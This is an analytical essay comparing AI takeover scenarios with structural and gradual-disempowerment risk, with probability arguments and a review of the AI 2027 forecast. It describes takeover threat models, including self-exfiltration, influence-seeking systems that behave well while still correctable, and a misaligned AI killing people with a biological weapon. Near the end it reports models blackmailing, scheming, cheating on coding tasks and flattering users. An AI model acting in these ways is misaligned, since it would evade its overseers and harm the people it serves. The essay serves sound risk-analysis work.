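# Biases in comparing AI takeover scenarios with structural AI risk

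## Takeover, structural risk and the question of bias

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) describe the danger in two main ways. In a takeover scenario, one or more AI systems seize control from humans through identifiable acts, such as copying themselves out of a laboratory and disabling anyone who tries to stop them. Structural risk arises from incentives, competition and institutions, so harm can occur without malice or malfunction by any one actor. For example, people may lose control of an industry if every firm hands its decisions to AI systems because its rivals have, even though no firm broke a rule and no system misbehaved.

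Either process could in principle end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers, but the precautions differ. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, recommends central control of the most advanced systems to guard against sudden catastrophe, and a network of bodies monitoring particular sectors to guard against gradual catastrophe. Anyone with a limited budget for precautions therefore has to judge how likely each process is. A takeover scenario has an event, a culprit and a plot, all of which structural risk often lacks. People who compare the two may be reacting to that difference in form. If so, their comparison is biased, meaning that it contains a systematic error of judgement.

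### The two kinds of account

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tells a two-part story of AI failure. He thinks failure will probably not look like the picture he wants to replace, in which a powerful, malicious AI system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Part I is about measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever ones work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because success can't be measured quickly. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, and Christiano expects their pursuit to end up determining society's direction. In his scenario, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies raise profits by manipulating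 their customers. People do get richer for a while, and informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, so there may be no moment when everyone recognises the problem.

Part II is about AI systems that seek influence. Training searches through patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking pattern will also score well, because good performance is a way to gain influence, so training cannot easily remove it. Such systems make themselves useful while humans can still correct them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of automation failures that humans cannot reverse, and the influence-seeking systems remain afterwards.

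Readers immediately disagreed about how much takeover this story contains. In the comments under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman objected that the wording led people to think no robot army ever seizes the world, and he cited a Vox article whose writer had apparently read it that way. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state. In the scenario he had in mind, robots do take over, perhaps roughly a year after things go wrong. The best-known alternative to the takeover scenario therefore includes a takeover near its end, which a careful journalist missed because the wording was mild.

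The label "structural" goes back to an article of the month before. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts were sorting AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both headings direct attention to the last step before the harm. The railways of 1914 fit neither. They ran as their builders intended, yet on one prominent interpretation their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on the First World War. (Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.)

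Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other main case is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep can be more useful than asking what set off the slide. They propose structure as an additional perspective, which helps when changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same, as they think is true in many situations. The Uber crash meets this test only in part, because one engineer who left the brake on would probably have saved that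 victim, but the pressure on every other engineer would have remained.

Kasirzadeh turns the contrast into two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from superintelligent AI takes the form of abrupt, large-scale events that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's potential. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. A single system spreads its effects everywhere in the decisive case, whereas in the accumulative case many systems damage separate parts of society and the damage compounds.

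However, an accumulative scenario can include dramatic events and attackers, and can be as vivid as most takeover scenarios. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, blackouts lead to market crashes and riots, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

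The purest structural account is the argument for gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out in six claims. In short:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought in order to run.
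3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both sources of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse. Companies can spend economic power on changing the law, for instance, and the new law can bring them more economic power.
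6. If the systems drift away from human interests together, humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly unable to keep themselves alive.

This argument does not depend on anyone plotting. Firms, governments and individuals follow local incentives, and those who refuse fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues also answer the objection that people would notice and use one system to fix problems in another. Suppose a state taxes AI profits to support its unemployed citizens. The citizens now depend on the state, but the state no longer depends on their taxes, so the economic remedy has weakened their influence over the government.

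The argument depends heavily on the second claim. The evidence for it includes states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and have become more independent of their citizens. This evidence is suggestive, but even those states depend on human officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society without this kind of dependence. That novelty makes the argument alarming, but it also means there is no close precedent to check it against.

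### Too little weight or too much

Some writers think people underrate structural risk because it lacks an event, an agent and a story. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, argues that accidents and misuse get most of the public's attention because of their "visceral and unambiguous character". The paper opens with a case from May 2023, when a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI-enabled drone attacked its own operator. Many press reports on rogue military AI followed. A day later, the Air Force explained that the story was a thought experiment.

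This charge relies on what psychologists call availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples or images of it come to mind. A person who remembers the drone story may rate rogue weapons as more likely, although the event never took place. Availability would favour the takeover scenario if a drone turning on its operator is easier to picture than a slow change in who makes decisions. Kilian does not measure any of this. The remark about public attention rests on two press citations, and people can pay attention to a scenario without believing it is likely.

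*What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same charge with a historical analogy. In *The Coal Question*, the economist William Stanley Jevons assumed that trouble would come when the coal ran out, so he never explored a future in which people kept burning carbon. If he had, he might have found early signs of climate change. By this analogy, misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) are the first obstacles we face today. They are easy to imagine and so absorbing that few people look past them.

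Vividness may not always help the takeover side. Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's post, worried that a vivid story about one AI risk can stick in readers' minds until they take it for the main one. He was referring to Christiano's own story, half of which is about slow decline, so skilled writing can evidently make structural risk vivid too. Krueger (2023) believes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural and is dismayed that more people do not see it that way. In the discussion below his post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, he wrote that he finds the structural story "more plausible to more people", because without it they dismiss the concern as science fiction. If he is right, stories about robot armies attract attention but make the risk harder to believe.

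The opposite charge is that people overrate structural risk because almost any social ill can count as an example. The definitions give this charge some support. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention monopolies, job losses, the erosion of privacy and unstable nuclear deterrence. Kilian discusses open-source norms, political polarisation and the effects of social media on teenagers, and holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, concedes in a footnote that a category built around especially important structural causes "would have vague boundaries". Someone who defines structural risk this broadly will see examples of it every day. The error would be to treat those examples as grounds for confidence in a much narrower claim, that structural forces will permanently end human control.

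Breadth is not a mistake in itself, since an outcome that many different routes could produce deserves a higher probability than any one of them, but the routes must lead to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak became a global emergency. The pandemic supports the claim that harm can spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the harm would be permanent, as it must be in an existential catastrophe, because societies recovered.

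### What would count as proof

Both charges concern subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something will happen. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50% probability that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

The conditional share is more useful for comparing structural risk with takeover. It is the probability a person assigns to one source being involved, given that an AI catastrophe occurs. Someone who puts 10% on an AI catastrophe of any kind and 4% on a structural one gives structural risk a conditional share of 40%. Krueger's "large majority" is a conditional share without a figure. A pessimist and an optimist can agree on the share while disagreeing widely about the total risk. Shares can add up to more than 100% when the sources overlap. For example, a person can consistently assign 70%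 to takeover and 60% to structural causes if at least 30% of the catastrophes involve both, as Part II of Christiano's story arguably does.

The normal way to check whether such an estimate is too high or too low is to compare it with a frequency, as an insurer can do for house fires. No one can do this for AI catastrophe because it has never happened, and Kasirzadeh notes that data on unprecedented risks can be scarce or unreliable. Waiting would not help much either, because if humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, that single outcome would be compatible with estimates of both 10% and 40%.

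The estimates are also rough. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano puts the expected loss from failing to align AI at 10% of the future's value, and calls this "kind of a random number". A reader who mistook it for a 10% chance of catastrophe would compare it with the wrong figures. A disagreement between two experts therefore does not show that either of them is biased.

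Researchers can still apply three standards. One is coherence, which requires a person's estimates to obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives 5% to an AI catastrophe of any kind and 6% to a catastrophic AI takeover has made an error whatever happens, since every catastrophic AI takeover is an AI catastrophe. Laboratory experiments on detailed stories can detect such errors, as can surveys that ask for both a total and its parts. However, an incoherent pair of answers does not show whether the person set the takeover estimate too high or the total too low.

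Stability under rewording requires answers to stay the same when only the description changes. Researchers use this standard in experiments on vivid language, in experiments that split a risk into more or fewer categories, and in surveys that ask two groups the same question in different forms. It is hard to change the form without changing the content. A version with a named villain gives readers new information, and they may reasonably adjust their estimate. Shulman's complaint about Christiano's wording shows that softer language can cause the same problem, since it led a reader to picture different events.

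To measure the accuracy of risk judgments, researchers need true answers, so they use hazards whose frequency is known. Death records show how many people tornadoes and diabetes kill, and comparing those records with public estimates or the volume of news coverage shows which kinds of hazard people exaggerate. Researchers can also test whether a remedy for bias improves accuracy by trying it on questions with known answers. Counts of news stories, research papers or policies about AI risk cannot show on their own whether a risk is exaggerated, because nobody knows how much attention each AI risk deserves.

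Of these standards, only accuracy shows whether people overestimate or underestimate a risk, and it does so only for other hazards. Inferring that someone who overestimates the risk of tornadoes also overestimates the risk of AI takeover is an argument by analogy. The analogy is weak in at least one respect, because people may dismiss AI takeover as science fiction, which they don't do with tornadoes.

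## How the probability of a story compares with that of a category

Coherence is the easiest of these standards to apply because it requires only arithmetic. The arithmetic matters here because people usually encounter AI takeover as one story with many steps, and structural risk as a broad category of outcomes that many different events could cause.

### Conjunctions and disjunctions

A story is a conjunction, so it comes true only if every event in it happens. By the conjunction rule, the probability that A and B both happen is at most the probability of A alone:

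P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The rule holds because P(B given A) cannot exceed 1. Adding a detail to a story therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, even when the detail makes the story easier to believe. (In experiments, people often break this rule.)

A category is a disjunction, meaning an outcome that occurs if any one of several things happens. If the routes to it are independent, so that what happens on one has no bearing on the others, the probability that at least one of them leads there is:

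P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the probability that one route does not lead to the outcome, and their product is the probability that none does.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two rules work together. A takeover story might have six steps: a company trains a system with goals nobody intended, safety tests miss the problem, the company deploys the system widely, the system copies itself to outside servers, it gains enough money and machinery to do without people, and nobody manages to stop it. If each step is 70% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Structural risk might have five independent pathways, through the labour market, elections, the armed forces, the media and the courts. If each has a 3% chance of ending in catastrophe, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about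 14%.

So the category is slightly more probable than the story, although each step of the story looks likely and each pathway in the category looks unlikely. Someone who compared a typical step (70%) with a typical pathway (3%) would wrongly conclude that the story is more probable.

However, the 14% assumes that the pathways are independent, which is hard to believe of real institutions. If all five lead to catastrophe in exactly the same futures, the total is only 3%. Partial dependence gives a total in between. Suppose competition between firms and states is fierce in one future out of ten, and each pathway independently has a 30% chance of catastrophe in that future and none in the others. Each pathway still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of catastrophe from at least one of the five is about 8%.

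Kulveit and colleagues argue that trouble in the economy, culture or the state makes trouble in the others worse, which implies that the pathways are dependent. That feedback may be a good reason to give each pathway more than 3%. But someone whose 3% estimates already allow for the feedback cannot add them up as if the pathways were separate.

Dependence has the opposite effect on a story, raising its probability. If the six steps each had a 70% chance and were independent, the story would have the 12% probability calculated above, but if one underlying cause decided all six, the probability would be 70%. Comparing a story with a category therefore requires saying how the parts depend on each other, which can matter more than the number of parts.

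### One story against a whole class

Even with the dependence right, comparing 12% with 14% is a category error because it sets one takeover story against a whole class of structural catastrophes. The story's probability is only a lower bound for the class of all takeovers, since an AI system could seize control in ways the story leaves out. For example, it might persuade officials instead of copying itself to outside servers, or the decisive system might come from another country ten years later. If the six-step story has a probability of 12%, three other stories have 5% each, and no two of the four can both happen, then the probability of a takeover is at least 27%.

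A person who disbelieves one takeover story and concludes that takeover is unlikely has mistaken the probability of the story for that of the category. The opposite mistake is to judge the whole category by one gripping story, which can raise the estimate far above what the story's steps justify.

Structural catastrophe also requires several conditions to hold together. Several institutions must fail people, attempts at correction must fail, and no faster catastrophe can come first. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI replaces most human labour and thought, a 50% chance that the economy, culture and states then all drift away from human interests, a 40% chance that every attempt at correction fails, and an 80% chance that no faster catastrophe comes first. These numbers are also invented, and each assumes the conditions before it. Their product is just under 10%, below the takeover story's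 12%, so anyone can reverse the ranking by choosing which risk to tell as a story.

The possibility of a faster catastrophe lowers the probability that a slow process will finish. If takeover has a 2% chance of happening each year, it has a 33% chance of happening within twenty years, and a structural decline that takes twenty years can finish only in the other 67% of futures. But the decline may also make takeover possible, since a society that has already handed its decisions to AI systems is easier to seize, so some futures belong in both classes.

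A fair comparison is between two stories or between two categories. Comparing categories is what matters for choosing precautions, but it is harder because nobody can list every story in either category. Arithmetic alone doesn't determine which category is more likely, but it does rule out the popular inference that takeover must be the less likely danger because takeover stories have so many steps.

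### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The best-known recent takeover story, *AI 2027*, shows how easily people confuse the probability of a story with that of a category. Published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, it follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate coding and then all AI research. China steals one of the models and the race tightens. During 2027 the systems become better at AI research than any human and show signs of having their own goals. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending it votes to continue, the systems far exceed humans at every mental task by the end of 2027, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending humans keep control.

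The race ending has a culprit and a plot but also involves a good deal of structural risk. By 2030 humans still formally approve decisions but have little power over them, because any country that refused to put AI in charge would have lost to one that did.

The five authors called the story their best guess and gave their goal as "predictive accuracy". They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They acknowledged that the story shows one of many possible futures and that it is much less certain after 2026. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AI to match humans generally. Their medians, the dates they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were somewhat later.

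Almost a million people visited the website of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* within a few weeks. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that it used narrative technique where it should have used forecasting. He compared readers' reactions to the Linda problem, an experiment in which people rate a detailed description of a woman as more probable than a broader one that includes it. He called the scenario a "house of improbable longshots". As an illustration, he supposed that it depends on eight independent conditions and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. The probability that all eight hold would then be about 4 in 100 billion.

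Marcus is right that an exact story of this length has a tiny probability, but his calculation cannot show that takeover is unlikely. His figure is so small mostly because he assumed, for simplicity, that the eight conditions are independent. They are closely related, since a laboratory that automates research early becomes more likely to reach the next milestone early. If a single cause decided all eight, the 5% he gave each condition would also be the probability of the whole story, which is more than a billion times his figure. He also observes that a delay in one step delays the whole timeline. That is a good objection to the date, but the probability of takeover includes later takeovers, such as one in 2040.

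The team that wrote the scenario accepts the conjunction rule before defending its use of detail. In *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked the co-author Eli Lifland how literally to take the scenario. Lifland replied that the team had tried to choose the most likely option for the main points, such as whether the AI systems are misaligned and how far governments get involved, but then had to fill in details they knew to be unlikely. For example, they had to give the AI a particular goal, and he recalled thinking the one they chose had a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

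He also explained why stringing together the most likely events would give a poor forecast. If there is a 3% chance of some extraordinary event each month, the most likely course for any one month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who always picks the most likely course will describe two years of calm. Yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so the most probable single story can be unrepresentative of what will happen. Lifland suspects the scenario contains too few surprises for this reason.

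The team had other reasons to write in this form. Working through a whole sequence makes people notice questions they would otherwise miss, and concrete predictions let others check later who was right. When the writer Jasmine Sun asked how a scenario forecast differs from speculative fiction, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. But the team did ask the blogger Scott Alexander to rewrite the text several times to make it more engaging, and Lifland told Filan that a scenario makes the danger feel more pressing or real than an abstract argument does. This partly supports Marcus. Making a story more gripping gives readers no new evidence, so it should not change their estimates.

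A single story also hides how unsure its authors are. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* gives two examples from the forecasts behind the scenario. Lifland's 80% confidence interval ran from two weeks to 18 months for one obstacle on the way to automated coding, and from one month to four years for making the coding systems fast and cheap enough. The story has to use a single date, so a reader sees only one point from each range.

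The direction of the resulting error is easier to predict for dates than for outcomes. Although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects AI to be extremely dangerous, its *Thoughts on AI 2027* criticises choosing the most plausible next step each time because this invites the planning fallacy. People commit this fallacy when they underestimate how long a project will take, as when a builder assumes each stage will go normally and leaves no time for problems. By this reasoning, a step-by-step story will tend to place takeover too early, whatever the chance that it eventually happens.

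### What the grading can show

The first results match that expectation. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than they had predicted. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. They had also predicted that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was more like 0 to 2 months.

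The 65% depends on how the grades are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Their choice makes their own scenario look worse, which is to their credit. Some of the correct predictions were also easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that a long passage on how companies train AI systems was already true when they published it.

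In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the team had dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025. The update also records a clear miss in the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. The team saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they were using.

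Strictly speaking, the story of *AI 2027* is already false because at least one of its details has turned out wrong, so its probability is now zero. Hardly anyone would conclude that AI takeover is now impossible, and the story's authors, who think events are roughly on track, just adjust the speed. Their claim must therefore concern a much larger class of futures that resemble the story. That claim is reasonable, but readers need to know how far events may depart from the story before they stop resembling it. They can't learn this from a "pace" multiplier, which measures how late events are and so works poorly for a future in which events take a different course.

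The grading is also weak evidence about whether takeover is more likely than structural risk. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis. Fast-growing revenue, useful coding agents and a close race between companies are about as likely on the way to gradual disempowerment as on the way to takeover, so they should barely change the relative probability of the two. The predictions that would distinguish them are about AI systems' goals and whether the systems hide those goals. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

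The grading supports a narrower but useful claim, that a detailed scenario can be approximately right about the near future, at least where its authors are extending existing trends. Someone who dismissed the whole text as fiction in 2025 should have been surprised by how well the first year held up. But the hard steps come later, and the authors had said that their forecast for 2025 and 2026 was better grounded than the rest.

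### Predicting the endpoint without the path

Defenders of takeover forecasts also answer the conjunction argument by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this way in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The usual illustration is a chess game between a beginner and a grandmaster. A spectator cannot predict the moves, and any particular sequence of forty moves is very improbable, but the spectator can be almost certain who will win. By the disjunction rule, the probability that the grandmaster wins is the sum of the probabilities of all the games that end that way, and that sum is close to one.

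Lifland makes an argument similar to Filan's about the end of the race scenario. The team had to supply the biological weapon as a detail, but he considers the outcome "overdetermined" once misaligned systems run everything and everyone defers to them. If the systems had not used that weapon, they would have had other means.

The logic is sound, and it rebuts the objection that takeover is unlikely because one method of attack seems far-fetched. Its strength depends on the evidence that different paths lead to the same outcome. In chess, that evidence comes from a huge number of recorded games between strong and weak players. No such record exists for contests between humanity and a superior intelligence, so the claim has to rest on an argument about what such systems would want and be able to do. People who reject that argument will find the outcome no easier to predict than the path.

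Even those who accept most of it agree only partly about the endpoint. Lifland gives less than 50% to misaligned AI killing everyone, partly because keeping humans alive would take so few of its resources, and he says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. They are much more confident that humans would lose control than about what would happen to them afterwards. Lifland's term "overdetermined" also applies only once the world has handed everything to misaligned systems, and several steps would have to happen in a row for the world to get that far.

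The argument that different paths lead to the same outcome can also support claims about structural risk. Kulveit and colleagues can say that it makes no difference whether the economy, culture or the state drifts first, because competition pushes all of them the same way. As with takeover, they would need to show that the paths converge, and in particular that societies that notice the drift cannot reverse it.

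### Carlsmith's estimate and the multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known step-by-step estimate of the risk, now mainly of historical interest, comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith divided the danger into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held. He put 65% on it becoming possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level, 80% on there being strong incentives to build them, and 40% on aligned versions being much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy. He then put 65% on some of these systems seeking power in damaging ways, 40% on this growing until nearly all of humanity had lost power, and 95% on that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. By 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

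Carlsmith's premises are far less specific than the events of *AI 2027*. They don't specify a company, country or weapon, so the product of their probabilities covers a large class of takeovers and avoids most of the category error. It still excludes some takeovers, such as those after 2070 or those by systems that nobody had strong incentives to build.

The main objection to this method is what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages that an outcome has to pass through, gives each a cautious probability, and multiplies them into a number close to zero. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. Trump won. One such case proves little, because events with a 2% chance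 do sometimes happen, but it shows how the error can arise. A candidate who has survived four stages has proved stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%.

Forgetting to update in this way is one source of the error. Another is reluctance to give any step a probability near 100%, which causes a larger error the more steps there are. If the right probability for each of six steps is 90%, the outcome has a probability of 53%, but a cautious estimator who gives each step 70% will report 12%. A list of steps can also leave out ways of reaching the outcome that skip a step.

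These are real dangers, and Marcus's eight longshots are exposed to all of them. But a product of many steps can also be too high if the list leaves out a necessary step, or if the estimator finds each step plausible because the previous one has set the scene for it. Carlsmith correctly asked for probabilities conditional on the earlier premises, so a critic has to say which of his six numbers is too low and why. He later raised his own estimate, but that change of mind does not show that the multiplication had misled him.

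Forecasters can check a multi-step estimate by also estimating the outcome directly, and then by dividing the argument into fewer or more steps to see whether the answer changes. The same check applies to structural risk. Kulveit and colleagues' case for gradual disempowerment has six claims. Someone who cautiously gave each claim 70% would arrive at 12% for the outcome, the same figure as for the invented takeover story. That would be a poor estimate, because the first two claims mostly describe how societies work today and deserve much more than 70%, while the claim that every system drifts at once may deserve less.

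## Whether structural risk is an unfalsifiable catch-all

Someone who assigns a claim a 70% probability should be able to say what would make it false. Critics think the term "structural risk" is broad enough to cover almost any bad outcome, so they doubt that people who believe in structural risk can do this. They call it unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. Critics of takeover forecasts make the same accusation.

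An unfalsifiable claim may still be true, but no observation can correct someone who gives it too much or too little weight.

### Four different complaints

People use "unfalsifiable" for at least four complaints. In the strict sense, it means that no observation could count against the claim. "Competition between AI companies will shape humanity's future" is an example, because it fits both a golden age and extinction. Rewording can't fix this unless the speaker decides what they expect to happen, and that would make it a different claim.

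The complaint that structural risk is unfalsifiable is often really about timing. Suppose someone predicts that by 2060 no national government will be able to switch off the AI systems it depends on. The prediction is falsifiable, since some government could still have that ability in 2060, but confirmation would come too late to be useful. Any forecast of a permanent catastrophe has this problem, however well worded. The forecaster can reduce it by saying what the same reasoning implies for 2028 or 2030.

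Definitions can also be broad enough to fit whatever happens. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of structural risk include both monopolies and unstable nuclear deterrence, so someone who forecasts "structural harm" can count either a monopoly or a nuclear crisis as confirmation. The forecaster can fix this wording problem by naming the harm in advance. Refusing to do so is a worse problem, because then no result can count against the forecast.

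Finally, believers in structural risk can reclassify any takeover as structural, because competition will nearly always have come before it. For example, an AI system might seize a country's power grid in 2032 after the company that built it skipped safety tests because a rival was about to release a product. That would be a takeover, and it would also be structural because competition helped cause it. Conditional shares can overlap, so the event can count under both headings. But it would be wrong to move it from takeover to structural and then conclude that takeovers are rare.

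A rule for overlapping cases would keep structural risk from becoming a catch-all. Rob Bensinger suggested one for separating misuse from accidents in the discussion under Krueger's post. If someone tries to become a dictator using an AI system they cannot control, he would count the result as an accident, because the person's intentions will make little difference to what happens. A similar rule might count a catastrophe as structural only if it would probably not have happened without competition. People would still disagree about particular cases, but the disagreement would be about whether competition caused the catastrophe.

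### A perspective or a category

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Clarke and Whittlestone, is the most careful treatment of the wording. They had noticed other people using "structural risk" for several different ideas, and were confused themselves about where the category ended. They propose treating structure primarily as a perspective, which means examining how incentives make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful.

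If "structural" describes a way of examining risks, it can apply to any risk, so asking what share of AI risk is structural makes no sense. Economists can likewise study any marriage, but it would make no sense to ask what share of marriages are economic. On this reading, Krueger's view that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural would be neither true nor false.

The question does make sense if structural risk is a category, but the category's borders are vague because nobody has said how important the structural causes must be. It also overlaps with accidents and misuse, as Clarke and Whittlestone's examples show. They see some incompetence as well as bad incentives in the Uber crash, so it is partly an accident. When researchers publish language models to gain prestige and others use them for mass misinformation, the harm is partly misuse.

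A few cases involve neither malice nor incompetence. For example, AI might help states find one another's hidden nuclear launch sites. Each state would then be less sure that it could retaliate after an attack, making war more likely even though every system worked as intended. Clarke and Whittlestone say that malice and incompetence are also absent from scenarios in which capable, well-meaning people hand over control step by step because they must to stay competitive. A category limited to such cases would have clearer borders, but it would be far smaller than the one Krueger has in mind, and its conditional share would be smaller too.

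They also suggest better questions, such as how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other precautions. For example, suppose the chance of a takeover is 10%, that slowing the race between companies would cut it to 6%, and that better testing would cut it to 8%. A government that can do only one of these should slow the race, and it doesn't need to decide whether the remaining risk is structural.

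In a later comment under the post, one of its authors was more doubtful about the scheme, which now seemed to them to introduce mostly "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". They argued that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and that nobody knows what it means for a risk to be "mostly" one of them. This is a serious concession about the label, but it does not weaken the claims about incentives. A person can give up the word "structural" and still predict that competition will lead companies to skip tests.

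The narrower term "gradual disempowerment" has also begun to lose its precise meaning. Kulveit and colleagues use it for one specific process, but *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, a short forum post, warns that people often use it for any scenario in which humans lose power slowly. (To taboo a word here means to avoid it so that you have to say what you mean.) The post suggests saying "disempowerment which is gradual" for the broader idea.

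One objection was that this probably wouldn't help. Most people would take the phrase "gradual disempowerment" literally whatever its inventors meant, and clarifying one word would only raise questions about the next, such as whether five years is long enough to be gradual. The response was that this confusion deserves special effort to clear up because it can create a false consensus. If ten people say they fear gradual disempowerment and mean four different things by it, each may believe the other nine share their view.

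Grouping different outcomes together can inflate estimates. In one online discussion of the paper, a participant put about 40% on an outcome like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, and about 10% on direct takeover by scheming AI systems. The 40% covers at least three outcomes, including the concentration of power in a few people, which critics of gradual disempowerment expect to happen instead. Someone who quoted the 40% as support for Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be including the probability of the main alternative to it.

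### The same charge against takeover

Takeover forecasts face most of these complaints too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, direct them at Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book's thesis is that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very unlike ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory about today's methods ought to predict something about the systems those methods have already produced. If it speaks only about future superintelligence, they consider it "functionally unfalsifiable". (They have a stake in the dispute, since they open by acknowledging critics who think their own work will destroy the world.)

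The demand is reasonable, but Barnett and colleagues don't apply it consistently. They also argue that the evidence contradicts the theory, because millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone, though the theory "would most naturally predict" that they would. If the theory made a prediction that failed, it is falsifiable. Their stronger complaint is that the theory is stretched to fit new evidence. They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models and, each time surprising evidence arrives, explain that their theory was compatible with it all along.

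Both sides stretch their views to fit the same evidence. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people and scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users excessively. They say this is just what one would expect if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues consider the behaviour very human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. Neither side appears to have said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien, so we can't use the list to decide between them. A fair test would have to define alien behaviour in advance, perhaps as the pursuit, across many settings, of goals that no human would have.

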